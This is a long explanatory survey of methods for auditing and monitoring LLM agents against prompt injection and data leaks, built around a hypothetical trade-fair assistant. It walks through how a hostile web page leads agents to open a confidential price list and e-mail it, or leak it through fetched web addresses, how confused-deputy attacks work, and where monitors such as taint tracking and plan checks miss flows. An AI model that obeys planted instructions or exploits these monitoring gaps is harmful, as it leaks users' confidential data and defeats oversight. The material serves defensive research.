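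In one test of the coding agent Aider, a project's README file gave an internal cloud address as the source of some documentation. Aider asks the user before it fetches a page, so a graph would show a guard on this path. But neither the confirmation prompt nor the fetching code checks whether the address is internal. Once the user agreed, Aider sent the request. The request is the evidence, so nobody has to interpret the model's reply. But the scenario's instructions also asked Aider to fetch the address, so the test does not show that the README alone would have been enough to trigger the request.

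Lv and colleagues used AgentLens to test five coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It marked 535 components as possibly weak, reduced them to 70 paths and validated 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have numbers in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. They include ways to make MetaGPT read files outside its working folder and to make Roo-Code change files outside its own. At least one of the twelve, which concerns a login code that Roo-Code receives over an unencrypted connection, is not the kind of authority leak that a path search looks for.

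A path that produced no violation is harder to interpret, because a guard may have worked or the test may have been poor. Lv and colleagues therefore also tested AgentLens on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, from a list that other people had compiled. It found 15 and missed five, with no false reports. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found at most two without the rest of the system, so remembering the public reports probably does not explain the result.

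### Eleven, three and none

Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with AgentFuzz and a static tool, Agent Audit, on Langflow, a program for building AI applications with little code, and on Aider. The table shows how many vulnerabilities they could validate from each tool's findings:

| Program | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

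The results suggest that multi-turn tests can find vulnerabilities that single prompts miss. In Aider, AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains to 44 dangerous operations. After the researchers removed irrelevant chains, AgentFuzz generated 30 starting prompts, none of which reached its target. Lv and colleagues also found that AgentLens validated fewer vulnerabilities in Aider when they removed its graph, its guard information or its multi-turn scenarios.

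Agent Audit's zero is weaker evidence about static analysis in general. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a tool that scans Python code and MCP configuration files for risky patterns but does not follow data from one function to another. On the paper's own benchmark, the tool found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms. In Langflow, it reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials. In Aider, it did better than AgentFuzz, so the ranking of the two depends on the program.

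AgentLens's developers ran the comparison, which covers only two programs. AgentFuzz looks for a narrower class of flaws than AgentLens does. There is no independent list of Langflow's vulnerabilities, so the eleven found could be most of them or a small fraction. Agent Audit scans 22,000 lines in less than a second, so a company could run it after every change and save the slower tests for new releases.

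### What a clean test is worth

If a test delivers the price list to a stranger's mailbox even once, the leak is real. A clean test proves much less. If a leak appears in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a leak appears in 2% of runs, an auditor who does 50 runs has a $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$ chance of missing it. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 149 runs. An assistant that handles a thousand such requests a week would leak about twenty times in that week. Even 50 runs without a leak show with 95% confidence only that the leak rate is below about 6%.

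These figures assume that every run tests the path. If agents follow it in only 27% of runs, as with Wu and colleagues' first requests, about 14 of 50 runs test it, and the chance of missing a leak that appears in 2% of those 14 rises to 76%. Many runs also stop early. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that, across four tasks, 42% of agent configurations finished in some repeated runs but not in others. An auditor should therefore record how far each run got and leave out those that stopped too soon.

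An agent's results can vary between runs even when the model's temperature is set to 0, which should make it always choose the most probable next word. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. One agent attempted the same set of tasks ten times at temperature 0, and the share it solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the task.

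Repeating one attack also provides little information about other attacks. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early experiment on this, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that is now long out of date. The average attack success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder than others, which made the average a poor guide to any one of them. In a separate test, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Fifty clean runs with one web page would not rule out a successful attack from a page with different wording.

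A clean result is also no longer valid once the company changes the model, the harness or the tools. Zhao and colleagues' results varied widely between models, and Lin and colleagues' results varied widely between harnesses.

Finally, tests built from a graph cannot cover routes that the graph omits. AgentRaft's graphs for its four test agents missed 67 of 720 real links between tools, or 9%. If such gaps occur at random, a route with three links has a 75% chance of being complete in the graph. AgentFlow's graphs also have gaps. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that executing more branches of an agent's code, a common measure of coverage in ordinary software testing, does not necessarily test more of the agent's behaviour. The same few lines can carry out any tool call that the model generates.

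### Testing the trade-fair assistant in stages

The trade-fair company could set up a copy of its assistant with a false price list, a test mailbox and a web page that the company controls to stand in for W. Each false price should be a number that appears nowhere else. The auditor then searches for those numbers in the mailbox and in the web addresses that R requests. The assistant's final answer to the employee is unreliable evidence because it may not mention the extra e-mail.

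A rare leak is easier to find in stages. Suppose that R repeats W's request in 40% of runs, O acts on it in 10% of those, and M sends the message half the time. The whole attack then succeeds in

$$0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

or 2% of runs. If the auditor gives O findings that already contain the request, the rate rises to 5%, and the chance that 50 runs miss the leak falls from 36% to 8%. This works only if the auditor's findings resemble what R would write, since O may respond differently to another wording. A leak in this test would also tell the company that it is relying on R to leave the request out.

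If the company has installed the filter that limits `send_email` to addresses the employee has typed, the auditor can test it without a model. A short program can call the tool with other addresses and check that the filter rejects every one. Unlike O or M, the filter should return the same result each time for the same input.

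## Tracking and checking the agent while it works

The company can also monitor the real trade-fair assistant, because fifty clean runs on a copy don't show how it will respond to a page written next month. While an agent runs, software can track where data goes, compare each tool call with a policy or a plan, and stop the call before it takes effect. Afterwards, a record of the run can help an auditor work out how a leak happened. These methods examine one actual run at a time, so they don't have to consider every route that the permissions allow. But they still have to determine whether the text of a web page influenced a later e-mail, which is hard to do with language models.

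### Following private data through a phone

In *TaintDroid* (2010), Enck, Gilbert and colleagues presented a modified version of Android that followed private data while apps ran, whereas FlowDroid examines an app's code without running it. TaintDroid attached labels to data from sources such as the GPS receiver, the address book and the phone's identification numbers. Whenever an app computed a new value, that value received the labels of everything that went into it. For an addition, the rule is

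$$a = b + c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau(a) = \tau(b) \cup \tau(c)$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the set of labels on $x$. Labels also stayed with data that one app sent to another or wrote to a file, though each message and each file had a single set of labels for all its contents. When labelled data reached the network, TaintDroid logged the labels, the app and the destination.

Enck and colleagues used 30 popular apps by hand for about 100 minutes. TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections, with no false alarms found. The researchers judged 37 to be clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings. The other 68 came from 20 apps. Half of the 30 apps sent the user's location to advertising servers without asking for consent. Android's list of permissions could not have revealed this, because it shows whether an app may read the location and use the internet, not whether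 the app sends the location over the internet. Tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14%. A later version of the *TaintDroid* paper reports a 32% slowdown, and says that a similar share of apps potentially misused data when the study was repeated in 2012.

Labels can spread too far. TaintDroid labelled one of the phone's identification numbers, which begins with codes for the country and the network. Android uses those codes as settings in many messages, so the label spread to everything else in those messages, and the researchers had to switch that label off.

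Labels can also miss a disclosure. Suppose an app sends the digit 1 if the user is in Paris and 0 if not. The digit reveals whether the user is there but has no label, because the app did not compute it from the location. This is called an implicit flow. Enck and colleagues did not track implicit flows, to avoid false alarms and a large slowdown, and they concede that a malicious app could use them to evade the system.

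### Why labels break at a language model

The rule for addition works because everybody knows which inputs an addition uses. A model's input is its whole context, and nobody can tell from the weights which sentence in it led to which tool call. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguish three ways in which content from a source can affect a sink:

- **Explicit content propagation.** The content reaches the sink, perhaps in other words. In their example, a web page leads a research agent to include a confidential patient note in a memo, rewritten so that no phrase survives.
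- **Implicit control influence.** The content changes which tool the agent calls, or whether it calls one, without appearing in the arguments. A poisoned search result describes a "compliance" procedure, and the agent sends its research results to an outside address when it would normally have passed them to a tool that runs code.
- **Asynchronous provenance reuse.** The agent stores the content and uses it in a later session. A financial forecast goes into memory on one day and turns up in a report three days later.

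The trade-fair attack combines the first two. The recipient's address travels from the page to `send_email` as text. The page also causes O to open the price list. Because the page contains no prices, a program that searched the outgoing message for text from the page would find little.

One approach is to assume that everything in the context influenced the output, which is safe but labels a great deal. Another is to estimate what actually influenced it, which is more selective but can be wrong.

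### Labelling everything the model has read

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, took the first approach in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data has one label for confidentiality and one for integrity. The confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dee another, only Ben and Cem may read a text that draws on both. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A model's output receives the combined label of everything it read:

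$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

where $\sqcup$ stands for this way of combining labels.

Ordinary code then checks each tool call against policies. One policy allows a consequential call only if the model's context contained only trusted data when it chose the call and wrote the arguments. Another allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The first policy stops prompt injection, and the second limits the damage if the first doesn't apply.

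The difficulty is that one web page makes the whole context untrusted, after which the agent can do almost nothing. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the main model. It stores them under variable names, and the main model sees only the names. Suppose the user wants a summary of three e-mails sent to a colleague:

1. The main model calls the e-mail tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted parts of the result in a variable.
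2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The summary goes into another variable.
3. The main model sends the second variable to the colleague. FIDES inserts the text only when it makes the call.

An instruction in one of the e-mails can distort the summary but cannot make the main model call another tool. In some tasks, the next step depends on what the e-mails contain. For these, the second model can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. A policy may let the main model read the answer and still act, because the answer gives an attacker control over only one bit.

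Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat environments, using GPT-4o. The table shows successful attacks after they removed misjudged cases, and the average share of ordinary tasks completed across the four environments when there was no attack:

| Agent | Attacks, no policies | Attacks, policies on | Tasks done, no policies | Tasks done, policies on |
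|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

Checking policies on an ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it could finish, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model that used the variables better, FIDES's completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with policies. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate, because the task requires something the policy forbids. For example, a banking task may tell the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it, which would let the file's contents influence a payment.

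The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses, but a company with a real mailbox has no list of the fields an attacker will use. FIDES also doesn't prevent every implicit flow. Someone who can observe which tools an agent calls may learn something from the choice, even if every argument is harmless. Costa and colleagues explain that a system could prevent this only by forbidding almost all outwardly visible calls after the agent has read a secret.

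Hiding text in variables protects the choice of tool better than it protects the arguments. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with CaMeL, another system that plans its tool calls before it reads untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. An attacker's message supplied a different ID, so CaMeL followed its plan correctly but let in the attacker. FIDES can require trusted arguments as well as a trusted choice of tool, but then the agent could not do what the homeowner asked.

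If the trade-fair company's employee types the recipient's address and asks for a summary of fairs, R's findings can stay in a variable, so O never reads W's instruction and has no reason to open the price list. But if the employee wants the price list sent to the organisers of suitable fairs, the addresses have to come from the web. The company would then face the same choice of letting web pages supply recipients or refusing the task.

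### Estimating what influenced a call

Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, takes the second approach. It examines the record of a run after the run has ended, so it can find a leak but not stop it. NeuroTaint builds a graph of tool calls and stores labels along with anything the agent saves to memory, which lets it connect a report to a document from an earlier session. For each sink, it then looks for traces of every source that could have reached it:

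1. It adds a unique code to the source's text when the agent receives it, and checks whether the code turns up at the sink.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the sink have in common.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and measures the angle between them. A cosine of at least 0.60 normally counts as a match.
4. It repeats the comparison with short pieces of the source, because one planted sentence has little effect on the vector for a long page.
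5. If it still finds nothing, it gives a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would have made the same call.

The last step checks for implicit flows by testing whether the agent would have made the call without the source. If it would not have, the source influenced the call. However, NeuroTaint prompts a model to predict what the agent would have done, which is weaker evidence than running the agent again. It also replaces only one source at a time. If two web pages contain the same instruction and either would have been enough to cause the call, replacing one would not change it, and the test may miss the influence of both.

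Existing benchmarks record whether an agent did something unsafe, not where the influence came from. Cai and colleagues therefore wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from the source was supposed to affect the sink. In the other half, the source and sink both appeared but had no such connection. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority result. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%:

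| Kind of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Source affects sink* | | | |
| Text or a code copied | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded | 45 | 37 | 34 |
| Small part of a long text used | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source not labelled untrusted | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Implicit influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
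| *Source does not affect sink* | | | |
| Source and sink merely both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Same topic, no influence | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Model already knew the content | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint found 37 of 40 implicit flows, which is impressive because TaintDroid did not attempt them. But it raised false alarms in all 14 cases where texts shared a topic and no flow existed. This is a serious weakness, because an agent usually searches for pages on the subject it will write about. If R reads about a fair in Milan and O then e-mails a colleague the company's own notes on that fair, NeuroTaint may well report a flow from the page. Its precision would have been much lower if the benchmark had included more such cases.

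The thresholds may also have made the result look better than it should. Cai and colleagues mention that "safe-control policies" used a stricter threshold of 0.95 for similarity of meaning. If that term refers to the scenarios without a real flow, the stricter threshold suppressed false alarms in exactly the cases where they could occur. An auditor could not set thresholds this way, because they don't know in advance which runs are clean.

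The comparison with FIDES is hard to interpret. FIDES blocks calls that untrusted data could have influenced, so it will flag many runs in which no influence occurred. But the FIDES baseline also missed 23 of the 40 implicit flows, although a system that labels everything the model has read should catch most influence within a session. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks. The baseline was probably a simplified version that missed some sources and sinks.

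A second model can help filter out the false alarms. Cai and colleagues gave NeuroTaint's 203 reports to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked which of the agent's actions a security filter should block. It dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight of the 187 real flows. This might be good enough for a company deciding which of last month's runs to investigate, but it would be a weak basis for stopping payments automatically.

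### Policies on the path of a run

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, builds a graph of the calls and information flows during a run and checks its paths against fixed rules, rather than estimating influence. The graph starts with the user and the first agent. Each tool call, result, message between agents and database lookup adds an edge. Unlike a static audit graph, it contains only what has happened so far.

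The rules refer to attributes, so that a company does not need a separate rule for every tool. Each tool has five:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What it acts on | local, external or physical |
| What it does | read, write or execute |
| Sensitivity | low, moderate or high |
| Integrity of its results | trusted or unfiltered |
| Privacy of its results | general or personal |

Agents have an integrity attribute, and databases have integrity and privacy attributes. A language model proposes the attribute values for the tools, and a person checks them.

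In the main example, a user asks an SMS agent to read a new text message. The message says to ask the settings agent to uninstall Slack, a chat program. The SMS agent has no tool for removing software, but it passes on the request, and the settings agent calls `Uninstall_App`. Before the call runs, SEAgent looks for a path that matches one of its rules. The relevant rule is:

$$\text{deny if } A \to \dots \to B, \quad A \text{ is external and unfiltered}, \quad B \text{ writes or executes with at least moderate sensitivity}$$

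Here $A$ is the tool that read the message and $B$ is `Uninstall_App`, so SEAgent blocks the call. Each agent used only its own tools, and a check on the settings agent alone would have allowed the call, because that agent has the right to uninstall software. The rule catches this call because the path includes the message's origin.

SEAgent's other rules cover untrusted databases, personal data on its way to an e-mail tool, and agents from unverified developers. The rule on unverified developers would stop a third-party search agent from getting a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. Ji and colleagues carried out this confused deputy attack on an existing framework. SEAgent can also ask the user for a decision. If no rule matches, it allows the call, whereas ScopeGate denies anything its policy doesn't list.

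On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark. On a third benchmark, API-Bank, it raised two false alarms, both in tasks that needed at least three tools. In each, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms but reopen a route for attackers, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

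SEAgent's low number of false positives may not carry over to other tasks. Its main rule resembles the policy that Costa and colleagues applied to an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, where the share of completed tasks fell by half. Ji and colleagues did not measure SEAgent's false positives on that benchmark. They have even less evidence about multi-agent systems. Their evidence for the confused deputy defence is a case study, because they found no large benchmark for such attacks. They ran their multi-agent test of usefulness without labels or policies, so it measured the software's overhead but could not produce false positives.

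For the trade-fair assistant, the company would probably label `fetch_web` as external and unfiltered, and `send_email` as a write of at least moderate sensitivity. SEAgent would then block both W's attack and the summary that the employee asked for, since both follow the path from the web through R, O and M to an e-mail. The general attributes are not enough to separate the two, so the company would also need a rule about arguments, such as one that allows only approved recipients. SEAgent supports such rules.

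Ji and colleagues also assume that tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to. The second assumption excludes accidents. A trade-fair organiser's honest request for a price list would still match the path, but if an agent misread its task and deleted the wrong local file, the deletion might match no rule.

SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' contexts after each user request. If it kept the graph, a web search in the morning would make an unrelated action in the afternoon look suspicious, and if it kept only the context, an instruction from the web could survive without any record of its origin. When a later request needs earlier information, a memory component retrieves the relevant entries and restores their edges. With this component, the agent's average accuracy on API-Bank was 68%, compared with 73% for an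 unprotected agent.

### A plan drawn from the request

The systems described so far classify data or tools and apply the same rules to every task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) instead starts from the user's specific request. Before the agent reads anything, a language model uses the request, the agent's standing instructions and the list of available tools to write a plan, called an intent graph. The plan lists the steps the task should need, the tools for each step, conditions on the arguments and any necessary order. An attacker's web page cannot add a tool to the plan, because the planning model never receives the page.

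Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan, which takes about six millionths of a second:

1. If the tool is not in the plan, or an earlier step is missing, the code blocks the call.
2. If the arguments break a condition, such as a recipient other than the one the user named, it flags the call for review.
3. If the call would make a step with administrative powers available, it blocks the call. This never happened with a malicious call in the tests.
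4. If the arguments repeat values from a call that failed a check in the last 30 seconds, it flags the call.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their e-mail addresses and a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an instruction to send an e-mail to an attacker, and the unprotected agent followed it. The audit blocks the call because `send_email` isn't in the plan.

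This brings per-call authorization close to least privilege for a single task, which an audit of the assistant's overall permissions cannot do. However, the plan has to cover in advance what the task will need, and at least 15% of the ordinary tasks needed a tool that the plan left out.

Shavit measured the results on 76 tasks that had not influenced the design. The full audit reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged at least one call in 40% of ordinary tasks. Softer versions had different costs:

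| Version | Attack success, first malicious call | Attack success, harmful step | Ordinary tasks flagged | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 45.7% | 45.7% | none | none |
| Tool list only | 10.2% | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full audit, including order | 3.3% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 13.4% | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
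| Full audit, local reads exempt | 11.4% | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

The flagged tasks include the blocked ones. The first two columns differ because many attacks begin with a harmless step, such as searching the user's mail, before the agent sends anything. If tools that only read the user's own data are exempt, the check lets this first step through but still catches the e-mail that follows. Most of the protection comes from the tool list. Checking the order of steps adds little protection but nearly doubles the share of blocked tasks.

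Another version sends flagged calls to a reasoning model, which is given the request, the plan and the earlier calls but no tool results. This reduced the share of ordinary tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1% on one of the three sets of plans, when the system checked tools and arguments and exempted local reads. The model released none of the 226 flagged harmful calls. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

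The exemption for local reads would be dangerous in the trade-fair assistant. A plan for e-mailing a summary of fairs should include `fetch_web` and `send_email` but not `read_files`. If the audit covers the calls of all three agents, the full version stops the attack when O tries to open the price list. With local reads exempt, O can open it. The condition on the recipient still catches an e-mail to W, but R could send out the prices by putting them in a web address it fetches. The plan would allow this because it permits `fetch_web` and cannot specify in advance which pages R will need. Shavit's plans left the arguments open in 61% of their steps. When Shavit exempted web requests too, attack success at the harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, which confirms that reading a page can also send data.

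The plan also records only what the person making the request wants. Shavit simulated sessions in which an intruder took over the user's account. The audit detected them no better than chance, because the intruder's requests produced new plans and the calls matched those plans. Like AgentRaft, the audit misses transfers that the user asks for but the company forbids.

### A simple filter and an older agent

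AgentDojo already includes a much simpler defence. Before the agent starts, a model reads the task and removes every tool that seems irrelevant, so tool exposure is set separately for each task. In runs with the same older agent and the same 76 tasks, the filter reduced attack success to 6.5%. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, so the filter did not noticeably reduce its usefulness. The filter cannot help against an attack that needs only the tools the task needs, as in the request to send price lists to the organisers of suitable fairs.

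Attacks succeeded less often with the full audit than with the filter, but Shavit does not claim that the intent graph is better, because the two sets of figures come from different kinds of test. Shavit tested the filter on a live agent, which could adapt to having fewer tools. For the audit, Shavit replayed recorded runs and noted which calls the audit would have blocked. The replay could make the audit look both safer and more disruptive than it is, because a live agent might find another way to carry out the attack or finish an ordinary task after a call was blocked.

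The recorded agent used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Shavit also ran a live pilot of ten tasks, with two attacks each, on a current agent based on GPT-5.2. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it, even though no defence was active. Shavit did not run the protected version because there was nothing for the audit to prevent. The fall from 45.7% to 3.3% was therefore measured on an agent that was far easier to mislead, and nobody has yet shown how much the audit adds for a newer one.

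The pilot doesn't show that newer agents are safe without such checks. No attack succeeded in its 20 runs, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, and Shavit used one standard style of attack that was not written for GPT-5.2. The pilot also didn't cover flows that need no hostile instruction. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark, NeuroTaint still detected 55% of the intended flows when Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, down from 94% with GPT-4.1 mini. They think stronger models stopped some attacks before they reached a sink. But a model that resists attacks may still copy a confidential forecast from memory into a report, because nothing in the forecast looks like an attack.

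### Reconstructing a leak afterwards

Suppose W's attack succeeds anyway, and the company finds that a competitor has the price list. The company's log of tool calls may show only that M sent an e-mail because O asked it to. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) describes Agent-BOM, a record designed for such investigations. It is named after the bill of materials that lists a program's parts, but it also covers what happened during a run.

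The record is a graph with two layers. The first contains lasting components, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and the second contains the events and states of a run: inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Edges show, for example, that an action used a tool, that a result went into memory or that one agent delegated work to another. Attributes record where something came from, how far to trust it, whether the user confirmed it and what it changed.

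An audit rule has four parts:

$$\mathcal{R} = \langle v_{\text{entry}}, P_{\text{back}}, P_{\text{fwd}}, C \rangle$$

The first is the place where the investigation starts, the next two are paths to trace backward and forward, and $C$ is the set of conditions that make the case a violation. For the trade-fair leak, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **Start at the suspicious event.** This is M's call to `send_email`, with an address that nobody at the company had typed.
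2. **Trace backward.** M's call came from O's message. O's decision to send it drew on a context that contained R's findings, and those came from W's page, which has the attribute "untrusted".
3. **Trace forward.** The mail service accepted the message, so the leak had an outside effect. The auditor can also trace forward from W's page to see whether R saved the instruction in notes that another task will read.
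4. **Check the conditions.** The call had an untrusted origin, that origin influenced the arguments, and the effect went beyond the employee's request.

The company can trace backward to find what it should fix and forward to find what else the same page may have affected. Deleting W's page from R's results would not help if O had already stored the instruction.

Li and colleagues wrote rules for ten categories of risk from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common security problems, and built a plugin that records runs of the agent OpenClaw. They report that Agent-BOM reconstructed the attack chains in four composite scenarios: poisoned memory that leads to misuse of a tool in a later session, a malicious component that runs code, an attack that spreads between agents, and abuse of trust and privileges. Four staged cases show that this is possible, but not how often Agent-BOM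 would fail on ordinary logs or attribute an attack to the wrong source.

The method assumes that the record captured the run faithfully and nobody has tampered with it. The company would have to keep the text of W's page as R received it, since W can change the page after the attack. It would also need R's findings word for word, with the parts that came from the page reliably marked.

Even a complete record can prove only that W's instruction was in O's context before O opened the price list, not that the instruction was the reason. NeuroTaint tries to solve this problem. O's recorded reasoning may mention the page, but the model generated that reasoning too, and it may be incomplete. The auditor can get better evidence by restoring O's context in a test copy and running it repeatedly, with and without W's sentence. If O opens the price list far more often with the sentence than without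 it, the auditor has good reason to think the page caused O to open it.

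## Checking that delegation only narrows authority

Monitoring a run can catch M as it sends the price list to a stranger. An auditor can also check beforehand what rights M received from O. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat the transfer of authority as part of delegating a task. If the system records each transfer as a grant, which lists what the subagent may do, the auditor can check two things. A child's grant $G_c$ must lie within its parent's grant $G_p$, and it must end when the parent's grant ends:

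$$G_c \sqsubseteq G_p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{active}(G_c) \Rightarrow \text{active}(G_p)$$

If both conditions hold for every delegation, no agent in the chain can have a right that the first agent lacked. Tallam's intersection of the rights along a chain then equals the set of rights in the last grant.

The trade-fair assistant fails this check until the company gives O rights to all three tools. Granting those rights hardly changes O's authority, because O could already cause all three to be used. With the change, any limit the company puts in O's grant also applies to R and M.

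### The grants in DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, present a monitor that enforces both conditions while agents run. Each grant has seven fields:

- **Holder:** the agent that may use the grant.
- **Purpose:** a path such as `fairs/mail`, which counts as part of the wider purpose `fairs`.
- **Labels:** the kinds of data the holder may handle.
- **Operations:** what it may do, such as read, transmit or delegate.
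- **Destinations:** where it may send data, such as an e-mail address, a shared memory or another agent. DelegateGuard calls these sinks.
- **Depth:** how many further levels of delegation the grant permits.
- **Revocation:** whether someone has cancelled the grant.

An agent can delegate only if its own grant is active and its depth is above zero. The monitor then compares the two grants field by field:

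$$\begin{aligned}
\text{purpose}(G_c) &\preceq \text{purpose}(G_p) \\
\text{labels}(G_c) &\subseteq \text{labels}(G_p) \\
\text{operations}(G_c) &\subseteq \text{operations}(G_p) \\
\text{destinations}(G_c) &\subseteq \text{destinations}(G_p) \\
\text{depth}(G_c) &< \text{depth}(G_p)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\preceq$ means that the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or part of it.

The monitor also checks every action that moves data. The agent must hold the grant, and the action's purpose must fall within the grant's purpose. The grant must list the operation, the destination and every label on the data. The grant and every grant above it must still be active. If any test fails, the monitor blocks the action. The check takes one or two microseconds and uses no language model.

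Revoking a grant also revokes every grant delegated from it. This matters when a user cancels a task while a subagent is waiting in a queue. If the system checks only a list of permitted tools, the subagent can still run and send its message.

### One recipient for the mailer

Suppose the employee wants the summary of trade fairs sent to a colleague, Ben, and types his address. The company could issue these grants for the request:

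| Field | O | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `fairs` | `fairs/research` | `fairs/mail` |
| Labels | web text, company documents | web text | web text, company documents |
| Operations | read, fetch, transmit, delegate | fetch, transmit | transmit |
| Destinations | O, R, M, the web, Ben | O, the web | O, Ben |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The grants of both children, R and M, lie within O's. O's list of destinations includes O itself because R and M have to reply to it, and they cannot have a destination that O lacks.

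This closes the e-mail route to W. If O passes on W's address, the monitor blocks M's message because M may write only to Ben. M also cannot create a subagent with a longer list of allowed recipients. But O's grant must include the limit too. If O could write to any address, W's text might lead it to start a second mailer that is allowed to write to W, and that mailer's grant would still lie within O's.

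Limiting M does not block the web-address route, in which O puts prices into a research task and R puts them into a web address. O's grant lets it handle company documents and send messages to R, so the monitor allows the first step. R's grant does not cover company documents, so the monitor blocks the second step if the prices still have their label. If they have lost it, the request goes through.

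The company can avoid relying on this by removing company documents from O's grant, since they aren't needed for a summary of trade fairs. O then cannot open the price list, which closes both routes.

Some tasks have recipients that nobody can list in advance, such as the organisers of suitable fairs. For these tasks, DelegateGuard's design requires a person or a company rule to confirm each new outside destination before it enters a grant.

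### Tests on five workflows

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows: sorting e-mail, scheduling, summarising contracts, reviewing code and following up with customers. They placed hostile instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. Each instruction was to send data to an outside address, give a subagent wider rights or act after revocation. They combined the workflows, places and instructions into 45 attacks, each with a benign control in which the agent did only what the task required.

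DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 controls. The researchers point out that this shows only that the program follows its rules, because every attack was constructed to break a rule. They also ran DelegateGuard on 517,401 e-mails from the energy company Enron. It made no errors, but it doesn't process the text of messages, so this mostly tested whether the software could handle the volume.

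In a second experiment, the researchers gave the hostile text to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked them all. Stronger models would probably propose fewer, but the monitor's decision does not depend on which model made the proposal.

The most realistic test had 90 runs, half of them with an attack. Agents based on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages over several turns and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. With the monitor, all 45 benign runs still finished their task. In one case, the model retried a forbidden transmission after the monitor refused it, and the monitor refused it again.

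DelegateGuard stopped every leak in four of the workflows, but all nine attacked runs of the fifth, code review, leaked. The overall rate of 0.20 is therefore not the chance that an attack on any given workflow succeeds.

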